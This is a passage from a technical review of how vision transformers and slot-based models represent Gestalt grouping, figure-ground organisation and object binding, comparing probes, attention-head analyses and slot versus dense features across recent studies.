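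Convexity had a real but much smaller effect, and symmetry had no clear effect. When the researchers trained probes directly on the convexity displays, accuracy rose to between 88% and 98%. The models' features therefore contain enough information to identify convex regions, but the features that separate objects from backgrounds in photographs depend only a little on convexity. The probes worked best in the middle layers, which is closer to the order vision scientists expect in people than Biscione and Bowers' result was. However, finding this information with a probe does not show that the transformer uses it to recognise anything.

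In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) changed the activity of BEiT to see what the changes affected. BEiT is a transformer that fills in hidden patches of an image by choosing from a fixed set of visual codes. Each of their 10,000 images showed a dart, a four-sided shape with a notch in its back. They hid the notch, so BEiT could either restore it or fill it in to make a triangle. BEiT usually made the triangle, which fits a preference for convex shapes.

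They then measured how much each attention head (one of several attention calculations in a layer) pushed BEiT towards either choice. One head in the first layer consistently pushed it towards the triangle. When they reduced that head's output to 30% of normal, BEiT tended to restore the notch instead. The head therefore has a causal effect on the choice, which a probe could not have shown.

It is less certain that the effect concerns convexity. In these displays, the triangle required black codes in the hidden area and the notch required white ones, so a head that favoured black would have had the same effect. Testing white darts on a black background would distinguish between the two explanations. Arnold and Gröbner tested only one network, so other transformers may not have a similar head.

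### Did natural images teach the principles?

The positive results have two broad possible explanations. One is that networks learn the Gestalt principles because they are useful for processing natural images. Measurements of photographs show that nearby, aligned edges often belong to the same contour, so a network that links them can predict or classify images better. The other is that the displays trigger features the network learned for different reasons, such as a detector for triangular road signs.

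If the first explanation is right, removing a regularity from the training images should weaken the corresponding principle, even if the images are otherwise similar. The principle should also extend to unfamiliar shapes and appear under different measures. If the second is right, the effect should depend on particular shapes or measures, and it should disappear when the displays match in the features that drive it.

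Kim and colleagues' networks trained on noise don't distinguish between the explanations, because noise would prevent a network from learning any useful features, including a triangle detector. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) changed the training images more selectively. They started with a masked autoencoder already trained on photographs, then trained one copy on 100,000 more photographs and another on "texforms" of those same photographs. Texforms keep much of the local texture and some coarse form but break up the objects.

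The copy trained on texforms was worse at completing Kanizsa shapes, scoring 0.26 for drawing edges in the right places, compared with 0.52 for the copy trained on photographs. Li and colleagues also showed both copies a cross with one arm hidden. The copy trained on photographs tended to restore the arm, which makes the cross symmetric. The copy trained on texforms almost always continued the nearby straight edge and left out the arm. Training without whole objects therefore preserved the local continuation of edges but not completion based on the overall shape.

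This is good evidence that the layout of training images affects completion, but it doesn't show how the principles first arise, since both copies started from a trained model. Leaving out the arm also means filling most of the gap with plain background. Training on texforms may have encouraged the model to fill gaps this way, which could also explain the weaker edges in the Kanizsa shapes.

The other results are mixed. The success of probes on surrounded shapes with random outlines supports a general principle. So does a control by Biscione and Bowers, who replaced the triangles in two sets of displays with unfamiliar shapes and found that the effect remained in nearly all the networks. But the closure results change with the measure, which suggests that the displays often trigger something narrower. Surroundedness, and perhaps proximity, therefore seem to be general in many networks, while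 the case for closure is still weak.

A grouping principle can help a network interpret natural images without reflecting the causes of things in the scene. Photographers often put a whole object in the middle of the frame, so a network could learn that surrounded regions are objects partly from how people take pictures.

A stronger test would train networks from scratch on artificial scenes that reverse a regularity, such as scenes where most objects are concave and the background gaps between them are convex. If the networks learned to treat concave regions as figures, that preference would have to come from the images. If they still favoured convex regions, the network's design or the training task would be the more likely source. The same method could test the common-cause assumption more directly, with scenes where neighbouring objects usually match in colour and the parts of each object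 usually don't.

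## Same-object signals inside vision transformers

A vision transformer has no slots, so any information it has about objects must be in its patch vectors or in the attention between them. DINOSAUR's success with DINO's features suggests that at least some of it is in the patch vectors. Representing which patches belong to the same object is one form of binding. Some cognitive scientists doubted that transformers could do it, since these networks have no built-in mechanism for grouping and no feedback from later layers to refine the results of earlier ones.

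### The IsSameObject probe

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), Li, Salehi and colleagues looked for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on a frozen network. The probe takes two patch vectors, x and y, and estimates the probability that the patches lie on one object:

P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

The term xᵀWy multiplies every entry of x by every entry of y, weights each product by a number in the learned matrix W, and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. W is symmetric, so the order of the patches doesn't matter.

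Suppose each patch vector is a single number, +1 on a dog and −1 on a fence. With W = 4 and b = 0, two dog patches score 4, and so do two fence patches, which σ turns into 0.98. A mixed pair scores −4, which becomes 0.02. A linear probe, which gives each patch its own score and adds the two, can't score a mixed pair below both kinds of matching pair, because its total for a mixed pair is always halfway between its totals for two dog patches and two fence patches.

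Self-attention compares patches in the same way as the quadratic probe. If Q and K are the matrices that produce a patch's query and key, the attention score is, apart from scaling, (Qx)·(Ky) = xᵀ(QᵀK)y. An attention head could therefore, in principle, use any signal that the probe can find, but the probe learns W from labelled objects, while the network learns Q and K from its own training task.

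Li and colleagues trained probes on ADE20K, a set of photographs with labelled objects. In most pairs of patches, the two patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The table gives the quadratic probe's accuracy at each network's best layer, and that layer's depth as a fraction of the network's total depth.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Depth of best layer |
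|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Unlabelled images | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Supervised transformer | Image labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| Masked autoencoder | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

Compared with always answering "different", the probe makes about 64% fewer errors on DINOv2-Large and about 14% fewer on the masked autoencoder. A rule whose only adjustable number is a cut-off on the distance between two patches' vectors reached 77.2%.

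The quadratic probe also beat one that first assigned each patch to a class, such as "car", and then compared the classes. Li and colleagues concluded that the signal identifies individual objects as well as classes. But when Sabri and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the procedure in *Objects as Addresses*, only 1.0% of the pairs came from two objects of the same class. A probe can therefore score above 90% by separating classes, such as dogs from grass, even if it never tells two dogs apart.

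The score therefore has at least three possible explanations. The signal might reflect local similarity, because nearby patches tend to look alike and to lie on the same object. It might also reflect the object's class, or the individual object. A local similarity signal should fade with distance, and a class signal should link patches on two different dogs. A signal for the individual object should link even distant patches on the same dog, but not patches on different dogs.

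### Separating binding from features

Li and colleagues assume that a patch vector h is the sum of two parts:

h = f + b

The feature part f describes what the patch looks like and what it shows. The binding part b (a vector here, not the constant in the probe) determines which other patches the patch belongs with. To isolate b, the researchers placed four identical red cars in one image and subtracted the vectors of matching patches, such as the front wheels of two cars. The features should nearly cancel, leaving the difference in binding. The differences fell into three distinct clusters, one for each car compared with the first.

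This result could reflect either binding or position, because every patch of one car is displaced from the matching patch of another by the same amount. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer can only use position to distinguish identical patches. Without position information, identical patches have identical queries, keys and values, so they remain identical after every layer.

Another image contained two identical red cars, a similar third car and a red boat. The probe distinguished these objects increasingly well up to the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, but in later layers it began to group the identical cars as one object. A linear probe also recovered each patch's position less accurately late in the network. These results fit the idea that the network uses position to separate individual objects and later discards some of that information in favour of class, but they come from very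 few images.

Li and colleagues tested whether the binding part matters by extracting it at layer 18 with the probe's matrix and shuffling it among the patches of each image. They then retrained simple segmentation classifiers on the altered vectors. Mean overlap with the true masks fell from 35.1% to 28.2% for separate objects and from 44.1% to 39.2% for categories. DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675.

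They also tried the opposite change, replacing each patch's binding part with the average for its object. This raised the overlap for separate objects to 37.0% but slightly lowered the overlap for categories, to 43.6%. The averaging used the true masks, so it gave the classifier part of the answer.

The damage from shuffling shows that the extracted part contains useful information, but that information may not be purely about binding. Li and colleagues describe the probe's clean split of the vector as a simplifying assumption. If the extracted part also includes features such as class, shuffling would hurt segmentation by disturbing those features. The rise in the loss is ambiguous too, because almost any disturbance to the vectors could make a trained network perform worse. Shuffling an equally large part chosen at random would help to settle this. Li and colleagues don't claim to have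 shown that binding improves performance.

### The signal weakens with distance

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used the same kind of probe to measure how the signal depends on distance. He took pairs of patches from one object and recorded how strongly the probe linked them at different separations. This formula fitted the results well:

P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

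Here d is the distance in patches. The first term is a local link that falls to about 37% of its value with every additional λ patches, and c is a floor that remains at any distance.

For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. CLIP gave similar values, with λ about 7.6 and c about 0.42. Singal could not fit a curve for the masked autoencoder, because the probe was close to chance at the layer he tested.

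On ADE20K, accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects (2 to 4 patches) to 61.6% for the largest (64 or more). Distance seems to explain most of this drop, since only large objects contain distant pairs. At a separation of 10 to 15 patches, the average probability for DINOv3 was between 0.54 and 0.59 in all four size groups.

Singal acknowledges that some decline is close to expected, since neighbouring patches have similar features. He considers the curve's floor more important. But the curve includes only same-object pairs, so the floor alone doesn't show that the probe recognises distant parts of one object. To show that, the probe would also have to link equally distant patches of different objects less often.

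The fitted λ varies with the probe and with how Singal groups the distances, so he treats it as a range. He also measured distance in a straight line, which can underestimate the path along a curved object such as a snake. The comparison between training methods used one layer and one probe per network. The decline appeared with three kinds of probe, but Singal does not identify its cause. Possible causes include how attention spreads, how the model encodes position, and the typical shapes of objects in the training images.

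Occlusion may also weaken the signal, as with the dog behind the fence. Singal found no clear effect once he compared objects of equal size. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did find one in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, but they measured how well a network's vectors reveal which features go together, for instance whether a scene has a red cube and a blue ball or a blue cube and a red ball. As they lowered the camera so that objects hid each other more, the share of this information that their probes could recover from DINOv2-Large fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. The results don't directly conflict, because a network could link the visible patches of a ball correctly and still lose the information about which colour went with which shape. Lowering the camera also changes how the objects look, so occlusion may not explain the whole drop.

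### Heads that follow a curve

Links between neighbouring patches could still group a large object if each patch passed the grouping on to the next. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori tested whether transformers use good continuation in this way. Their images contained two identical blobs of one colour, 5 to 12 pixels apart, on a plain background. They trained the IsSameObject probe on these images, then tested it on two scrambled versions. They rotated each patch of the blobs in place in one version and swapped the patches' positions in the other. Both changes kept the contents of the patches but broke the smooth outline.

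The probe reached 98.7% accuracy on whole blobs and 87.2% on scrambled ones using DINOv2's best layer. With the masked autoencoder, it reached 99.0% and 87.3%. Accuracy was lower on scrambled blobs for all seven networks, by 6.1 to 11.9 points. The probe had never trained on scrambled images, so part of this gap may reflect unfamiliar input. Accuracy on scrambled blobs was still far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the probe must also have used other cues, such as proximity.

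Tartaglini and Lepori then looked for attention heads that respond to continuity. They slid one patch of a blob's outline out of line and measured how much attention it received from the neighbouring outline patches. They repeated this with the patch rotated, and calculated:

continuity index = attention with the original patch / attention with the rotated patch

Index values below 1 were set to 1. An index of 8 means the neighbours gave the patch eight times as much attention when it completed the curve. The heads with high indices were mostly in the first four layers, and their response peaked when the patch lined up exactly and declined as it moved away. Untrained networks had no such heads beyond the first layer. The same heads tended to score highly on open curves and on objects in photographs, with an average correlation of 0.66 between the sets of images.

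To test whether these heads contribute to binding, Tartaglini and Lepori replaced the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads before each probed layer with their average values. In every network, this harmed the probe more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones for at least one layer. Replacing these heads' outputs was often more selective than removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers. But they report the most selective layer for each network, which makes the effect look stronger than it is on average, and they call the results positive but "somewhat preliminary". Many networks also have more than five such heads, so the others could compensate.

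The heads are a specific mechanism for local grouping that doesn't rely on similar colour alone. They also respond to the outline of an unfamiliar blob, so they don't depend on recognising an object class. It is not known how much they contribute in photographs, where many other cues are available.

### Two objects of one class

Singal found that the probe was worse at telling apart two objects of the same class, such as two dogs, than two of different classes, such as a dog and a fence. A probe that tracked individuals would do equally well on both. At the layer where the difference was largest, accuracy on same-class pairs was 13.5 percentage points lower for DINOv2 and 12.5 points lower for DINOv3. The difference stayed between 12 and 14 points when he matched the pairs by distance or by object size.

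As a baseline, Singal used a cut-off on the cosine similarity of the two patch vectors. This baseline's deficit was only 4.8 points for DINOv2 and 6.0 for DINOv3, so feature similarity explains less than half of the probe's deficit. He infers that the binding signal contains a class component and suggests that this component produces the floor in the distance curve. The floor and the deficit tended to rise and fall together across layers, but he measured only four layers per network.

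Some of the deficit may come from the probe rather than the network. A probe learns whatever separates its training pairs, and if few of those pairs show two different objects of the same class, matching class is an excellent cue that a pair comes from the same object. The networks could contain better information about individual objects that training gave the probe little pressure to use.

Sabri and colleagues avoided this problem by examining the comparisons inside attention heads instead of training a probe. They also removed the easier cues. If one pair of patches on a zebra was three columns and one row apart, they included a pair with the same offset on two different zebras. They then measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a same-object pair scores higher than a different-object pair. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

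Similarity between ordinary patch vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight networks. The best comparisons of queries, keys or attention scored 0.62 to 0.81, mostly in a few heads. Values, the vectors that attention copies from patch to patch, were better at indicating the category. A network can therefore represent in one part of its calculation that two patches are both zebra, and in another part that they belong to different zebras.

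The patches of one object also tend to attend to the same region. Sabri and colleagues call the average position of a patch's attention its address. For example, a patch that gives 75% of its attention to column 4 and 25% to column 8 has an address in column 5. In one head of DINOv2, addresses distinguished pairs of different body parts on one person from pairs of the same part on two people with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for patch vectors. A head and a leg look very different, so similar appearance can't explain this.

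Appearance also can't explain how the model tells identical objects apart. When Sabri and colleagues pasted two identical zebras into a scene, each had its own address. Moving one copy shifted its address by 4.7 patches on average, and the other's by only 1.0. They measured this in a late layer, where Li and colleagues' probe had begun to merge identical cars. Both results can be right, because a head may use a small part of the patch vector that the probe gives little weight.

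In 215 photographs, they also took a patch on one person and replaced the part of its query that responds to position with the same part from a patch on another person. Before the change, the first person received 50 percentage points more of the attention than the second. Afterwards, the second received 22 points more than the first. Random changes of equal size had almost no effect. This is causal evidence, but only about where that head attends. Two later heads still attended more to the first person.

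These results partly support each of the three readings. Class accounts for part of what the probe measures, and local similarity would produce the decline with distance. But neither can explain why one person's head and leg share an address while identical zebras don't, so some attention heads must distinguish individuals, at least by location.

### What each training task rewards

None of these networks had labels for individual objects, so something in their training must have made binding useful. DINO trains on two altered views of one photograph. One copy of the network, the teacher, processes one view, and another copy, the student, processes the other. As *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) sets out, the loss is the cross-entropy between their outputs:

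loss = −(sum of q(k) × log p(k) over all entries k)

Here q is the teacher's output and p the student's, each a list of probabilities calculated from a single vector that summarises the view. If one crop shows a dog's head and the other its tail, the student can reduce the loss by representing what the crops share, which could be this particular dog, dogs in general or the lawn. Geusen and Konukoglu (2026) point out in *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* that two crops often show different objects, in which case the loss encourages patches to encode the surrounding scene.

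Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, retrained networks with parts of this procedure removed. They tested whether patch vectors could match corresponding points on different objects in the same category, such as the left ears of two dogs. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

| Training | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Two large crops of one image | 31.2% |
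| The same, plus eight small crops | 32.0% |
| The same, plus predicting features of hidden patches | 42.5% |
| One crop with two sets of colour changes | 20.1% |
| Crops from two images of one category | 7.3% |
| Predicting features of hidden patches alone | 6.8% |

The useful signal comes mainly from making a network's vectors agree across two displaced views of one scene. Making them agree across two different dogs works much less well. However, the test rewards the network for giving the ears of two dogs similar vectors, so this finding helps explain the class component but not the separation of individuals.

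The reasons are more speculative for the other training tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that image labels teach a network about the main object, and that a caption such as "the red car" could lead it to group all the patches of the car. Neither task clearly rewards separating two similar cars, unless the caption mentions both.

The results for masked autoencoders are the most puzzling. Knowing which visible patches belong to the same dog should help a network fill in a hidden patch of that dog, yet both Li and colleagues and Singal found little binding in these networks. Other tests have given different results. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to decide whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object, with the distance between dots matched across same-object and different-object pairs. The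 classifier scored 80.7% with a masked autoencoder's features, compared with 70.6% to 72.2% with features from transformers trained on labels. The next table compares masked autoencoders with DINOv2 on five tests.

| Test | DINOv2 | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of patches (Li and colleagues, accuracy) | 90.2% | 76.3% |
| Two dots (Adeli and colleagues, accuracy) | 89.0% | 80.7% |
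| Same-class pairs (Geusen and Konukoglu, AUC) | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| Same-class pairs with matched offsets (Sabri and colleagues, AUC) | 0.795 | 0.812 |
| Two identical blobs (*I Walk the Line*, accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.0% |

The masked autoencoders do worse only in tests where class can help, and the two kinds of network are about equal when both patches come from the same class or from identical blobs. Masked autoencoders may therefore lack easily accessible class information more than they lack binding. The comparison is rough because the networks differed in size and training images.

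Adeli and colleagues also gave their task to 72 students, who were right 90% of the time. DINOv3 reached 91.9%, and its features predicted people's response times better than any other network's did. The original DINO scored 76.5%, less than the masked autoencoder, so DINO's objective doesn't guarantee good grouping. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also had much more training data.

Adeli and colleagues also trained four networks on labels while making the similarities between their patches match those in DINOv3. Accuracy on the dot task rose by about 8 to 18 points. Geusen and Konukoglu trained for binding more directly, with a loss that uses true masks to pull patches of one object together and push them away from all others, including those from objects of the same class. Their method, which also included other changes, scored 0.850 on same-class pairs, compared with 0.801 for ordinary image-level training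 on the same photographs.

### Individual objects and shared causes

A network that represented a shared cause would link two patches because one thing produced both. The closest example is the person whose head and leg share an address, since these parts look different from each other and another person's head and leg have a different address. But people in photographs usually have their legs below their heads, so the network could have learned only which arrangements of parts are common.

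The network keeps the identical zebras separate, so resemblance alone isn't enough to make it merge two objects. But the copies are also in different places, so the network could be separating them by location without inferring separate causes. The zebras even have a common cause in the broad sense, since both came from one photograph.

When one object appears in several separate pieces, position alone does not determine which pieces belong together. Li and colleagues show a picture in which the probe links disconnected regions of one deer and distinguishes that deer from others that overlap it. This is a promising example, but the regions are fairly close together and belong to a familiar kind of animal. A harder test would keep two visible pieces fixed and change only the evidence about what connects them, such as the width of the pillar between two ends of a car. If the network's grouping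 changed in the right direction, the location and appearance of the pieces alone could not explain it. None of these experiments makes that comparison, so they establish that there is a signal for individual objects, but not that the network infers what produced them.

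## Slots compared with dense features and segmentation models

Pretrained vision transformers already encode much of the information needed to tell which patches belong to the same object, so it is unclear whether forcing a model to divide a scene into slots helps any further. Compressing a few hundred patch vectors into seven slots loses detail, and later stages can't easily undo a bad grouping.

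### The case for slots

Researchers often argue that a model with a separate vector, or slot, for each object should handle new combinations of familiar things better. Wiedemer and colleagues proved this under certain conditions. The argument is simplest for new combinations of whole objects. It is weaker for new combinations of properties, such as a blue cube when the training data contained only red cubes and blue spheres, because one slot holds both the colour and the shape. Even so, Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) found in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* that object-centric models could handle new combinations of properties too.

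Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested this in three artificial worlds. In one, ClevrTex, each object is one of 192 combinations of shape, size and material. They kept 20% of the combinations for testing and trained on some or all of the rest. A transformer answered questions about each image, using either DINOv2's 256 patch vectors or seven slots from DINOSAURv2, a version of DINOSAUR that reconstructs DINOv2's features. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about images of the unseen ClevrTex objects.

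| Answering network | Combinations used in training | Patches | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 |
| 2 layers | 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 |
| 2 layers | 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 |
| 5 layers | 80% | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 5 layers | 40% | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 5 layers | 20% | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots helped the small network a lot, but the larger one did better with patches when it had seen a wide variety of objects. In the other two worlds, slots led by at most 1.6 points, and the larger network usually did slightly better with patches. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots generalise better when data, variety or computing power is limited. The evidence is much stronger for the small network, since slots led by at most 0.4 points in any world with the larger network and the fewest combinations.

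Compression alone doesn't explain the benefit of slots. With the centres of seven k-means clusters in place of slots, the small network scored 16.5 points lower than with patches in the most varied ClevrTex setting. But slot attention had been trained on images from each world, while DINOv2 and k-means had not, so familiarity may account for part of the difference.

Slots also let a model change one object without changing the others. In *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026), the decoder draws each slot separately, so replacing a slot replaces one object in the image. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) used this separation to hide some objects' slots over a stretch of video and train a network to infer them from the others. The network's predictions then helped a second model answer questions about what would have happened if the scene had been different.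 Accuracy on these questions was 47.7% without hiding during training and 68.8% with four of the seven slots hidden. Hiding an object represented by patches would first require knowing which patches belong to it.

The third use is planning, where a robot can predict the results of many possible action sequences and choose the one whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. Predicting a few slots takes much less computation than predicting hundreds of patches. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, Nam and colleagues' planner used about 1% as many input numbers as DINO-WM, a patch-based planner, and planned more than eight times as fast with comparable success.

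*GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) reports better results as well as smaller inputs. Its slot-based planner succeeded 92.9% of the time on average over four simulated tasks, compared with 84.8% for DINO-WM, although the DINO-WM scores came from another paper. In a cleaner comparison within the same system, the model averaged 83.1% when it planned with a single vector for the whole scene. A version that learned its slots mainly by reconstructing images scored 82.3%, so the benefit depends on how the slots are trained.

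Better slots seem to help planning. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, kept the planner's design fixed and gave it slots from successive stages of training. On the block-pushing task, success rose with the ARI (r = 0.96) and then levelled off. When they changed the objects' appearance, the slot-based planner held up best, DINO-WM was almost as robust, and a planner trained from scratch failed badly. Pretrained features may therefore explain much of the robustness.

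Slots also did well in a robot imitation task, but the comparison with dense features wasn't fair. In *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a cube and move it to a target. The arm succeeded 55.0% of the time with slots, 32.6% with one vector per image and 31.7% with a coarse grid of 16 patches. With all 196 patches it succeeded 1.0% of the time, but memory limits had restricted that version to a single frame.

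### Cutting objects out with a segmentation model

Slot attention may be unnecessary if the only aim is a separate vector for each object. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) used a segmentation model to cut objects out of the picture and encoded each one alone. On MOVi-E, a set of rendered scenes with 11 to 23 objects each, the segmentation model HQES had a mean best overlap of 63.8%, compared with 29.9% for the best slot method, FT-DINO.

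They then tested whether isolating objects helps a classifier ignore misleading backgrounds. A network that associates ducks with water might fail to recognise a duck on a lawn. Their method, OCCAM, works as follows:

1. A segmentation model or slot method produces a mask for every object.
2. For each mask, OCCAM paints everything else grey, crops the picture to the object and enlarges it.
3. CLIP encodes and classifies each crop separately.
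4. OCCAM chooses one mask as the main object and gives CLIP's answer for that crop.

The table shows accuracy in percent on four tests with misleading backgrounds. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the figure is the accuracy on the group of images where the classifier is least accurate.

| Test | CLIP on the whole image | FT-DINO masks, chosen using the label | HQES masks, chosen using the label | HQES masks, chosen without it |
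|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 92.1 | 96.0 | 86.8 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-9 | 91.9 | 93.8 | 95.2 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6 | 57.7 | 68.0 | 60.4 |

The main results use the correct label in step 4, choosing the crop for which CLIP gives that label the highest probability. This could raise accuracy even with arbitrary crops, because each extra crop is another chance for CLIP to favor the correct label. Rubinstein and colleagues present this method as a test of the separated objects rather than a usable classifier, and report that its results with HQES are very close to those from classifying the true main object. The last column uses the crop with the lowest average uncertainty across five versions of CLIP. The gains are smaller, and accuracy on ImageNet-9 falls below that of ordinary CLIP. Isolating objects can clearly help, but a practical system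 also needs a way to select the relevant object without the correct label.

From these results, they argue that the original goal of obtaining separate representations of objects "has been largely achieved". The claim is reasonable for someone who just needs good masks. But HQES learned from masks for about 151,000 images, and SAM, which did similarly well, learned from masks for 11 million. Because those masks already specify where each object ends, the success of these models doesn't explain how a network, or an infant, could discover objects without being given masks.

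Rubinstein and colleagues question whether object-centric learning should avoid labels, and point out that infants also learn from motion and depth, not just still images. This is a good argument for training on video, but a learner still has to work out the objects from motion and depth, whereas a segmentation mask marks them directly.

### Slots as input to language models

In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey and colleagues compared slots with dense features on a more demanding task, answering questions about pictures. They connected four slot methods (DINOSAURv2, FT-DINO, SPOT and GLASS) to pretrained language models and trained the combinations on this task. They did the same with the dense features on which each method is based.

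The gap between dense features and slots was largest on RefCOCO, where the model has to locate something from a description, such as "the man in the red shirt". With the language model Phi-4, dense DINOv2 features scored 65.5%, 59.8% and 61.6% on the test's three versions. FT-DINO, the best slot method, scored 43.9%, 34.8% and 39.6%, lower than even the dense features of the original DINO. The gap was much smaller on questions about whether a named object was present, where dense DINOv2 scored 86.8% and FT-DINO scored 82.5%. The slots apparently preserved information about which objects were in the picture better than their exact positions. Slots sometimes did better than dense features on questions about depth and distance.

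#### Bad grouping or lost information?

A slot can fail in two ways. Its mask might cover half a dog and some of the lawn, so that even an accurate vector describes a mixture of the two. Or the mask might fit the dog while the vector leaves out the dog's colour. To separate these problems, Dey and colleagues kept each method's masks but replaced each slot's vector with the average of the original DINOv2 patch vectors inside its mask.

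If the average does better than the slot, the problem must be in how the slot's vector was produced, because both use the same masks. Comparing averages from two methods tests their masks, because the vectors are computed from the same features by the same rule.

The table gives results with the language model Vicuna-7B on two general tests of visual understanding, MME (in points) and CV-Bench (in percent). The last column shows how often a simple classifier could identify an object's category from its vector.

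| Masks | Vector for each mask | MME | CV-Bench | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2, 7 | Slot | 1,510 | 56.5 | 62.8% |
| DINOSAURv2, 7 | Average | 1,537 | 56.2 | 62.8% |
| FT-DINO, 7 | Slot | 1,436 | 55.5 | 49.1% |
| FT-DINO, 7 | Average | 1,614 | 58.5 | 61.2% |
| FT-DINO, 64 | Slot | 1,433 | 57.3 | 66.4% |
| FT-DINO, 64 | Average | 1,584 | 58.2 | 74.6% |
| FT-DINO, 144 | Slot | 1,452 | 56.9 | 68.9% |
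| FT-DINO, 144 | Average | 1,600 | 58.7 | 77.7% |

Grouping matters, since averages under FT-DINO's better masks scored higher on both general tests than those under DINOSAURv2's. FT-DINO's slots also lose a lot of information, because averages under the same masks scored much higher. But DINOSAURv2's slots and averages scored almost the same, so slot attention doesn't seem to make this loss unavoidable.

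Two differences between the methods might explain this. FT-DINO adjusts the DINOv2 encoder during training, while the averages come from the unadjusted encoder. Its slots are also smaller, with 256 numbers each compared with DINOSAURv2's 768. The experiment shows that information is missing from FT-DINO's slots, but not which step loses it.

Increasing FT-DINO's slots from 7 to 144 made categories much easier to identify but barely changed its MME score, which stayed about 200 points below dense DINOv2's 1,661. Having too few slots therefore can't fully explain the gap. However, FT-DINO was trained with seven slots, so a model trained with more might use them better.

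#### A more favourable verdict

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, used nearly the same procedure and described slots as competitive with DINOv2. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a good result. On GQA, a test of questions about photographs, DINOSAURv2 scored 5.5 points below dense features in Singh and colleagues' experiment and 7.4 points below in Dey and colleagues' experiment, which used a similar language model. Singh and colleagues emphasise that the slots came this close with seven vectors instead of 196, while Dey and colleagues emphasise that the slots still scored lower.

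The dense features were also stronger in *Lost in the Slots*, where DINOv2 scored 87.9% on the test of whether an object is present, compared with 83.3% in the other study. DINOSAURv2 scored about 82.5% in both. Dey and colleagues used images of 336 by 336 pixels, which DINOv2 divides into 576 patches. A larger image produces more dense feature vectors, but the number of slots stays at seven. The studies also used different language models, so resolution may not explain the whole difference. Singh and colleagues also didn't include RefCOCO, where slots did worst.

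The averaging experiment explains why the two papers seem to conflict on whether good masks matter. Singh and colleagues found that a model's score for finding objects was a poor predictor of how well it answered questions. Of the four models they compared on this point, FT-DINO had the best masks but the lowest accuracy on a general question-answering test. FT-DINO's masks come with poor vectors, so the benefit of the masks appears only when the vectors are replaced.

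A correct answer also doesn't show that a model used the right slot. Singh and colleagues therefore devised a score that combines answer accuracy with slot use. For a question about two objects, it takes the two slots that most affected the answer and measures how well their masks cover those objects. Wrong answers score zero. Their slot model answered 71.4% of the questions correctly but scored only 15.9% on this measure. Poor masks explain part of the drop, since the score was 41.3% when they used the model's masks without checking which slots had affected the answer. The rest suggests that the language model often used slots other than those holding the relevant objects. However, they estimated each slot's effect from how the output would respond to a tiny change in that slot, which is only a rough guide.

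Slots also did worse in a test of combinations, in which a model had to choose between a correct caption and a nearly identical wrong one, for instance with two objects' colours swapped. DINOv2 scored 88.1% and the best slot model 83.2%. This is consistent with Kapl and colleagues' results, where the advantage for slots came mostly from a small network trained on limited data. Training large language models on more than a million examples is much closer to the conditions in which dense features caught up.

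Dense features still leave room for improvement. Dey and colleagues used a detector to find the objects named in each question and blacked out the rest of the image. This raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-VL, which uses dense features, from 78.7% to 81.9% on the test of whether an object is present. Most of the gain remained when they encoded the intact image and then replaced only the background patch vectors, so the irrelevant objects had mainly interfered with the language model. Selecting the patches of relevant objects can therefore help without compressing them into slots, though here the detector was given the names of the objects to find.

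## Camouflage as a test of grouping

Animal camouflage has evolved over millions of years to mislead viewers, unlike the colours and movements in nearly all the scenes described so far. Birds eat the moths they find, so moths that are harder to find leave more offspring, and their disguise improves over the generations. This makes the common-cause assumption less reliable, because a uniform area of brown on a trunk where moths rest may be part moth and part bark. Palmer and Rock could treat camouflage as a rare exception, but birds that feed on these moths have to find them despite it.

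### Matching the background and breaking up the body

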